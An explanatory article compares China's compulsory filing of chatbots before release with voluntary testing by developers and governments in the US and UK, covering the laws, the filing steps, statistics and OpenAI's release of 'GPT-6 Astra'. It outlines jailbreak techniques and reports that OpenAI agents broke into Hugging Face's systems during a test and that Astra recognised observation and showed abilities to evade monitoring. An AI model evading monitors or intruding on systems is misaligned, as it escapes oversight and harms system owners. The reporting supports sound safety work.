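# Compulsory government review and voluntary developer testing of AI chatbots before release

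## What it means to check a chatbot before release

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online services, published draft rules for chatbots and other programs that generate text, images or video. Ye (2023) reported for Reuters, in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, that companies would have to submit a security assessment to the authorities before opening such a service to the public. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT a little over four months earlier, and Chinese firms were rushing to offer similar chatbots. Baidu and Alibaba had already demonstrated theirs, but *Chinese regulator to introduce mandatory security reviews for ChatGPT-like services* (TechNode, 2023) reported that the public could not yet use them.

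China began requiring a form of government review before release in August 2023. No national law in the United States or the United Kingdom requires developers to pass a government review before releasing a chatbot. Testing in both countries depends on developers' own practices and their agreements with government testers. The American arrangement came into dispute during 2026, and by December members of Congress had proposed several bills that would make review compulsory.

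### Terms

A pre-release security assessment is a review that a state requires a chatbot to pass before anyone offers it to the public. A voluntary evaluation is pre-release testing that no law requires, whether the developer does it alone or involves outsiders. Both can use the same prompts and score sheets, but a developer breaks the law only if it skips the required assessment. Skipping a voluntary evaluation may still break a promise the developer made.

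Licensing goes further than an obligation to test because it legally forbids release until an authority has approved the model. If the authority does not respond, the developer cannot release it. Among the American bills of late 2026, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act fits this definition. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models.

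In a filing (*bei'an* in Chinese), the provider submits a model or an algorithm to the CAC and receives a number once the CAC accepts it. A filing may differ little from a licence in practice, though it sounds milder. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cite a report that eleven companies had completed filings by 4 September 2023 and had "received approval" to open their services. The report left unclear whether the rules had required all eleven to file.

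In an audit, an auditor from outside the company checks whether the developer's own controls work as the developer claims. The auditor may do some testing of the model, but the finding concerns the company's procedures and does not by itself stop a release. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 provides for such audits. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended.

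Audit and licensing are easy to confuse because some proposals use both words. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have a new Commerce Department official license "independent verification organisations", the outside bodies that check developers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). A bill of this type is not a licensing regime for models, because the licence goes to the auditor.

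### Who compels the review, and who does the testing

Arguments about "mandatory government testing" combine two independent questions, whether the law compels the review and whether the state or the developer carries out the tests. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, addressed them separately in Washington in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he wanted reviews of powerful models to be compulsory, and that he thought outside testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

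His own bill, the American AI Security Act, would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, access to the models the bill covers, and the NSA would review them before their first release. Congress has not passed the bill.

A government can also require developers to do the testing themselves. The South China Morning Post described the Chinese draft of April 2023 as a demand that every product pass an assessment by the CAC. The final rules, known as the Interim Measures, are worded differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) uses a translation of Article 17 in which providers "shall conduct security assessments" and file their algorithms. The article applies to services "with public opinion attributes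 or social mobilization capabilities", a narrower class than the draft's. On that wording, the state requires the assessment and the company carries it out. Officials can still inspect providers under Article 19, and Sun and Zeng note that a provider must then explain its training data and algorithms and supply technical support.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also works by agreement.

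Voluntary testing is the in-house evaluation that developers do before most large releases, without any law requiring it. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, are a recent example.

These combinations leave out a third kind of tester, the outside organisation. METR, an American nonprofit, evaluates models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and, as Hatheway points out, accepts computing credits from the laboratories it works with. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both have outside organisations do the checking. Some laws also require something other than a test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes statutes in California, New York and Illinois that deal with transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds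 them.

### What testers do

Testers find out what a chatbot does mainly by running it. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters set during training, so nobody can check it by reading its program.

The simplest method is to give the model a list of prompts and score its answers. Testers often repeat each prompt several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and mark every answer against a rule fixed in advance. People can mark a small set, but for a large one testers commonly use a second model as the marker and check a sample by hand. The scores are then combined into a rate. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, on safety when a model operates a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes (cases where the model acted against what its developer intended) was 18.8%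 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

A chatbot that passes every test can still fail after release. Suppose testers run *n* independent prompts and see no bad answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 prompts, that rate is 0.3%, so a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day could pass without an error and still give up to 3,000 bad answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will type, which is hard to know before release.

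Testers also try to defeat the chatbot's safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that block particular questions or answers. To get round these, a red team may present a forbidden request as part of a novel, split it into harmless-looking pieces, translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, or hide an instruction in a document for the chatbot to summarise. One success is enough to prove that a gap exists, but gaps may remain even if the team finds none, because the result depends on how skilled its members were, how long they had and how much access the developer gave them.

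Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do if its safeguards failed, so testers often use a version with its refusals or filters switched off. They might have it try to break into a simulated computer network or solve laboratory problems that normally require a specialist, and compare its performance with that of people. A safety framework or a rule may set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would check models for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

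The Chinese draft dealt largely with other concerns, including, according to the South China Morning Post, socialist values and content that suggests subversion, violence or pornography. Officials in Beijing and Washington could both truthfully say that a chatbot had passed their tests, though the two sets of tests might have measured almost none of the same things.

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, but that assumption is weaker for the newest models. When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra also began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. OpenAI still rated Astra's alignment as strong overall.

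### The model and the service

A model is the trained system that turns a prompt into an answer. A service is what a company builds around the model for customers, such as standing instructions, filters, a search tool, age checks and a record of conversations. Many services can use the same model, and some are run by companies that had no part in training it. A filter can make a service safe to offer even if the model would answer almost anything without it. A model that behaved well in tests may also behave differently once a company connects it to email accounts and payment systems.

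The Interim Measures distinguish generative AI technology from its providers. Article 22 defines the technology as models and related technologies that can generate content, and a provider as any organisation or individual that uses it to offer a service, including through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. The duties fall on providers, and only when they serve the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public is outside the rules. Sun and Zeng mention an expert opinion on the CAC's own public WeChat account that supports such internal use and the supply of the technology from one organisation to another. The provider's location makes no difference, so the rules cover a foreign chatbot that people in China can reach.

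American policy since June 2026 attaches to the model. Under Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. If they do, it counts as a "covered frontier model", whatever products its developer makes from it. (A frontier model, in general usage, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.)

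The meaning of "release" depends on what is being checked. For the CAC, release is when a service opens to the public. The American order provides for government access before a developer passes the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before any public launch. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, there may be no service to examine, and whoever downloads it can leave out the developer's filters.

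### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- 11 April 2023: The CAC published its draft and opened it for comment until 10 May, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*
- July 2023: The CAC and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August.
- 21 July 2023: The White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments, among them internal and external security testing of their systems before release.
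- November 2023: The British government launched the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- November 2023: The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department turned into CAISI in June 2025.
- 2 June 2026: President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to covered frontier models before release.
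- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day.
- 10 November 2026: Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.
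- 19 November 2026: Three members of the House announced the outline of a bipartisan bill in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan issued a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
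- 3 December 2026: Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a news release that Targeted News Service carried.
- 3 December 2026: Companies that had signed the accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- By 4 December 2026: Jacobs and her colleagues Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had put out a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, under which, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies.

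## The case for state approval before release, as China practises it

The text of China's rule became narrower between April and July 2023, but regulators have applied it to nearly every chatbot that the Chinese public can use. The procedure companies face today therefore resembles the April draft more than the July version.

### From the draft to the final rule

Article 6 of the April draft required every public generative AI product to be assessed under a 2018 regulation on online services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The draft also raised the level of review, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun. Under the 2018 regulation, assessment reports go to cyberspace offices or police bureaus at prefecture level (the tier below a province) or above, whereas under the draft they would go to the CAC itself.

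Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) keeps the assessment duty only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" and refers their providers to "relevant national regulations" for the assessment. The article does not name the CAC as the recipient or explicitly require the assessment before launch.

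The final text also added the exemption in Article 2 for organisations that do not serve the mainland public. Any separate state rules for AI in news publishing, film or literature take precedence.

The drafters relaxed other duties as well. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data was accurate and objective, while the final text requires them to take "effective measures" to improve it. The drafters also dropped a three-month deadline for stopping a model from generating the same illegal content again.

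Sun and Zeng attribute several of these changes to industry, naming Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii, CloudWalk and research institutes affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Their evidence, which includes public statements about the draft, makes the influence likely but does not prove it. The ministries responsible for industry, science and economic planning also joined the CAC in issuing the final version, which contains three articles favourable to business that the draft lacked.

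Officials have applied Article 17 broadly, although Sun and Zeng read it as a targeted rule that spared most services an assessment. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, point out that the regulations never define "public opinion" or "social mobilisation". They found that in practice the filing duty reaches all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users. According to Zhong Lun, officials also applied the 2018 regulation to virtually any product through which users exchange information. A general chatbot will discuss politics with anyone who asks, so officials are unlikely to exempt it.

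### The steps of a filing

China has no single national checklist, and details vary by province. The outline below draws mainly on Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance services to foreign companies.

1. The provider assesses its own service and writes a report, which in 2023 normally ran to more than a hundred pages, according to Zhong Lun. The report describes the model, the origin of its training data, the filters and the test results. Pi and colleagues add that the provider must hand over its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling data. A national standard of 2025 sets out what the tests should cover.
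2. The provider submits the file to the CAC office in the province where it is registered. A foreign company usually needs a Chinese entity to do this.
3. Officials try the product. The provider supplies working test accounts and a technical contact, answers questions and repairs faults. Sabio names a common cause of delay: the report describes a safeguard that is missing or ineffective in the version officials are testing.
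4. The file goes to the national CAC, which completes the filing together with other departments. This is the least visible stage. Pi and colleagues could not establish from public material how officials verify technical submissions.
5. The CAC issues a number and adds the service to its published list. The provider must then display the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page. If the filed information changes, it has ten working days to report the change.

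A full filing can take several months, and the CAC guarantees no time limit.

### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

Companies often confuse model filing with two related procedures, algorithm filing and registration. Algorithm filing is the oldest of the three. The CAC introduced it for recommendation systems in 2022 and later extended it to synthetic media and generative AI. Registration is a lighter procedure for apps that call a model another company has already filed.

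| Procedure | What the authorities examine | Where the provider applies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | The algorithm's purpose, risks and management, using a template for its category | The CAC's online portal |
| Model filing | The model, its training data, the safety of its answers and the controls around the service | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC |
| Registration | An app or function that directly calls a filed model | The local CAC office |

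A new public chatbot will often need both an algorithm filing and a model filing, which Chinese practitioners call "double filing". The two are recorded separately. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 filed algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. This is far more than the number of services on the CAC's generative AI list, partly because the algorithm count includes recommendation and search systems.

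### Where practice goes beyond the written law

Article 17 contains nothing about separate model filing, testing by a provincial office or app registration. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing that model filing involves.

Lawyers had taken Article 6 of the draft as the authority for the long reports that the CAC was demanding from developers of large models. In 2023 the law firm Zhong Lun noticed that the CAC was still asking for these reports, even though the final text had dropped the instruction to declare an assessment to the CAC. The firm thought "relevant national regulations" could mean either the 2018 regulation alone or any other law that calls for an assessment.

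For a consumer chatbot, China's filing requirement is in effect a licensing requirement. Pi and colleagues describe the system as "pre-market approval" and treat operating without a filing number as illegal. Some app stores also ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new product.

### Three cases

Suppose a start-up trains its own model and wants to offer the mainland public a general chatbot through an app. Officials will almost certainly place the product in the public-opinion class. The start-up files its algorithm, goes through the five steps above for the model and opens the app once it has a number. It would also need a full filing if it instead downloaded an unfiled open-weight model and ran it on its own servers.

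A bank that gives its employees an assistant for searching internal documents doesn't have to file or register it, because Article 2 puts the tool outside the Interim Measures. Data protection law still applies when employees enter customers' details. If the bank later opens the assistant to customers, it becomes a provider under the Measures. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a practice guide from August 2026, advises companies with both internal and customer-facing uses to assess each separately.

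In the third case, a travel company adds a trip planner to its app and sends users' questions to a chatbot model that another firm has filed. The developer's filing does not cover the app, so the travel company registers the planner with its local CAC office and displays the model's name and number. Mondaq describes an unnamed company that assumed the developer's filing was enough and launched without registering. Local officials found the product during an inspection, treated it as a separate public service and told the company to complete the procedure.

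The travel company could write its own instructions for the model or connect it to a database of hotels and would normally only have to register. Retraining the model is more likely to require full filing. Sabio's guide says any change to the model's parameters requires it, but Mondaq finds no published threshold for how much retraining is too much. Officials may consider whether the model's abilities have changed substantially and who now controls it. If the travel company used a foreign model with no Chinese filing, it generally could not use the registration route.

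### Filings up to October 2026

At the latest count, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered 955 apps or functions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave these figures in its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC's first consolidated list had contained 117 services.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August 2026.

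| Date | Services filed | Apps registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC accepted 497 filings, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, with local offices adding 68 in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. One likely reason is a national campaign that the CAC began in April 2026, which targeted missing filings and registrations early on. Companies are also building more products on other firms' models, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each factor contributed.

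The list now includes AI that runs on the phone itself. In July the CAC announced that seven such services had been filed, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, as 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reported.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026 China has added to the filing procedure but not replaced it. On 10 April the CAC and other departments issued measures, effective 15 July, for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional companionship. According to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, the measures create a security assessment for dangers such as self-harm and emotional dependence, separate from the assessments involved in model and algorithm filing.

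A provider must carry out this assessment when it launches a companion service, adds a companion function, or uses new technology that substantially changes the service. It must also do so when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when there are signs of a risk to national security or the public interest. The CAC can demand an assessment at other times. Translation tools and office assistants fall outside the measures unless they build a lasting emotional relationship with the user. The companies behind several leading apps responded by announcing that they would close their AI agent services on 15 July or move them to separate apps. By the end of October, the CAC's list included a companion service filed under the ordinary procedure.

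A second change is still a proposal. On 3 July the CAC reopened consultation on a revision of its general rules for internet services, which date from 2000. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) lists new provisions on labelling AI content, recommendation algorithms and handling serious AI risks. None of these would alter the filing steps. But Article 59 would require training material to conform to "core socialist values", according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管*. Comments closed on 2 August, and by late August the government had not announced that it had adopted the revision.

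### The argument for approval

The first argument for China's system concerns competition. Where testing is optional, a careful developer may fall months behind a rival that skips it. Compulsory filing removes that advantage because every company offering a public chatbot must file, whether it is Tencent, Apple or a start-up with a single product. Small companies make up much of the register, where 76% of the organisations that Pi and colleagues counted had filed only one algorithm.

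Approval in advance also establishes who is responsible before anyone is harmed. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible as producers of online content, and Sun and Zeng note that a provider cannot shift all of this responsibility to users through a service agreement. In an algorithm filing, the company names a responsible employee and signs a commitment. Registration adds the apps built on each model to the record. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, officials already know which company runs it, which model it uses and what safeguards the company claimed to have. Article 14 then requires the provider to stop the illegal output, correct the model and report the matter.

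Pi and colleagues give this argument some support by comparing China's register with a British one for algorithms used in the public sector. British departments describe their own tools, nobody outside checks the entries, and a department that fails to register faces no formal consequence. In 2022 two police forces published an entry for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse and promised to assess its impact before using it. By 2025 the entry still had no assessment, and only other sources revealed that the project was on hold. The British register has a different purpose and does not cover commercial chatbots, but the example shows how entries can fall out of date when nobody enforces their upkeep.

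The third argument is public order, which Article 1 expresses as national security and the public interest. A chatbot can repeat a false claim to many people before a regulator hears of it, and a later correction will not reach them all. On this view, the state should examine a service with that reach before it opens, as it would inspect a large building before letting people in. Article 4's prohibitions include promotion of terrorism, incitement of ethnic hatred, and obscenity, which many other governments also restrict.

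Defenders can add that the approval requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing products. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the final Interim Measures as an attempt to control information while encouraging innovation, citing the exemption for research and the lighter duties on training and filtering. Some local governments pay companies to comply. Shenzhen, for example, has offered up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. The growth in filings is consistent with this account, but the CAC's totals do not show how many products companies delayed, weakened or never submitted.

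### Objections and replies

Censorship is the most serious objection. Article 4 also forbids content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image, and providers must submit lists of blocked keywords for review. A company that wants approval therefore has a strong incentive to make its chatbot refuse political questions that officials might dislike. Asia Society describes control of information as the government's top priority and notes that the government checks other risks less strictly before release. For example, discrimination is illegal, but providers audit their own systems for it.

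The official answer is that a service offered in China must obey Chinese law, whatever its subject. A more persuasive reply is that a state could adopt the procedure without China's list of forbidden content. It could require assessments, live tests and a public number while examining only fraud, privacy or help with weapons. This defends approval in general, but it is a much weaker defence of China's own system, where political control is one of the stated purposes of the review. The proposed revision of the internet rules would extend that control. Gao Shuchao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, argues that it would make individual users more responsible for forbidden content and assert Chinese censorship rules abroad.

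Critics also object that the CAC decides largely out of public view. It publishes the names and purposes of services it has accepted but keeps the detailed assessments private. For algorithms, it releases batches of Word documents that the public cannot search as a single database. Its notices on generative AI give the number of services that completed filing but not the number it turned away, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC rejects services for weak safeguards, political risk or poor paperwork.

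Some of this secrecy has a good reason. The files contain trade secrets, which Article 19 requires officials to protect, and a published list of blocked words would help people evade the filters. Pi and colleagues also argue that even entries with little detail are useful in aggregate, since they show things such as which companies and regions are building AI. But the CAC could keep the trade secrets and blocked words confidential and still publish the number of refusals, with a general reason for each.

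Regulators' discretion is harder to defend. The law leaves "public opinion attributes" undefined, provincial offices set their own detailed requirements, and there is no published threshold for retraining a filed model. To learn which rules apply, a provider may have to ask the officials who will judge its application. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether regulators can fully verify the technical detail they demand.

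The best reply is that officials needed room to learn. Pi and colleagues describe the register as a structure to which the CAC could add new duties as the technology changed, without designing a new system each time. Some of the early uncertainty has also gone. In 2023 Zhong Lun expected that the CAC would have to issue specific guidance on assessments, and the 2025 standard now gives companies a common baseline. Asia Society complained that the Interim Measures did not distinguish between companies that publish a model's weights and companies that offer the model through an interface. Practice guides now place the filing duty on whoever deploys an unfiled model for the public, not on a developer that only publishes the weights. That interpretation comes from practitioners, however, and the CAC could change its practice without amending the Interim Measures.

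## The case for voluntary testing by developers

In China, a company needs the CAC's acceptance before it opens a chatbot to the public, while in the United States and the United Kingdom the company decides when a model is ready. It usually follows its own policy, and it may let government testers examine the model first. Supporters of voluntary testing think the people who build a model are best placed to find its dangers, and they are wary of giving officials the power to hold back a release.

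### From a safety framework to a release

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind calls each of its capability thresholds a "critical capability level", while OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and reserves Critical for the most serious dangers.

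The companies follow roughly the same steps. Each names the abilities it considers most dangerous, then tests every new frontier model for them. OpenAI tracks three: helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself.

A model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is, so the tests have to account for refusals. OpenAI runs some tests on a version of the model without refusals. In others, it counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper estimate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about creating a biological threat, and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Only the higher score was above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

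If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development. The company can therefore still release a model that reaches a threshold if it judges the safeguards good enough.

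At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. When the model comes out, the company publishes a report on the tests and safeguards, called a system card.

Some voluntary testing now overlaps with legal duties. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Neither law requires developers to get government approval before a release.

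### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, came at an awkward time. In July 2026, some of the company's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model meets the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

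OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before and acted before it was certain. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's written reasoning wherever it ran as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model's abilities.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave details of a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run. The new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the work unless they can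 establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company built a second version of the test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

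In the hardest exercise, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user account into one with full control in less than 12 hours.

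An outside security firm, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for Sol, but the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue for a lower rating, but it relied on its own experts' exercise and rated Astra Critical.

The company then had to judge its safeguards. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks and Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the attackers had designed these prompts to defeat earlier models.

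OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added decoy targets that they had no permission to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

Four private red-teaming firms also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with writing attacks, and the company added protections against them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. When testing Sol, SecureBio had noted that answers to such requests vary a good deal in how risky they are.

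OpenAI's staff put the evidence into an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on this report, and management decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card contains a summary that omits details that might help attackers.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities. Only a small group of testers could use them at first, and access was due to widen later through Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted security workers. The standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

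OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Government testing by agreement

Developers can also invite the government to test their models. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials may evaluate models before public release and continue afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models.

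The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The government can therefore renegotiate a voluntary agreement when its priorities change.

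Voluntary testing can help developers find and fix security flaws. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025) summarises OpenAI's September 2025 update on its work with both institutes. In one early result, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The partnerships also included joint attempts to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse.

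UK AISI has no power to demand a model or delay its release, so it has to fit its testing into the developer's timetable. Before OpenAI launched Astra, UK AISI ran four evaluations of how well people could follow and monitor the model's reasoning. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model actually evaded it. It was also unable to complete its tests of Astra as an agent before the launch, and warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI published these caveats in the system card.

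On 16 October 2026, the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their controls, jointly with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists among them a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment. The company's own leadership decides whether the work may begin.

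### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The White House came close to a stricter policy in the spring of 2026. In early May, Axios mentioned reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. The accounting firm EY notes that the administration shelved an earlier draft of the order after officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. The version Trump signed on 2 June relies on cooperation.

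Section 3(a) of the order, as published on the White House website, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Agencies may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

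Section 3(b) describes what a developer may do under a voluntary framework:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

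The 30 days are a maximum, and the developer counts them back from the release to partners, which may come before the public launch. The section does not require the developer to wait for a result or act on one.

Section 3(c) rules out reading Section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the NSA found a dangerous ability during its 30 days, it could warn the developer but could not use this order to stop the release.

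The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that they had finished. The official who confirmed this did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that talks on the next steps were under way. Weeks later the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public can read the order but not the terms on which companies take part.

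### The September accord

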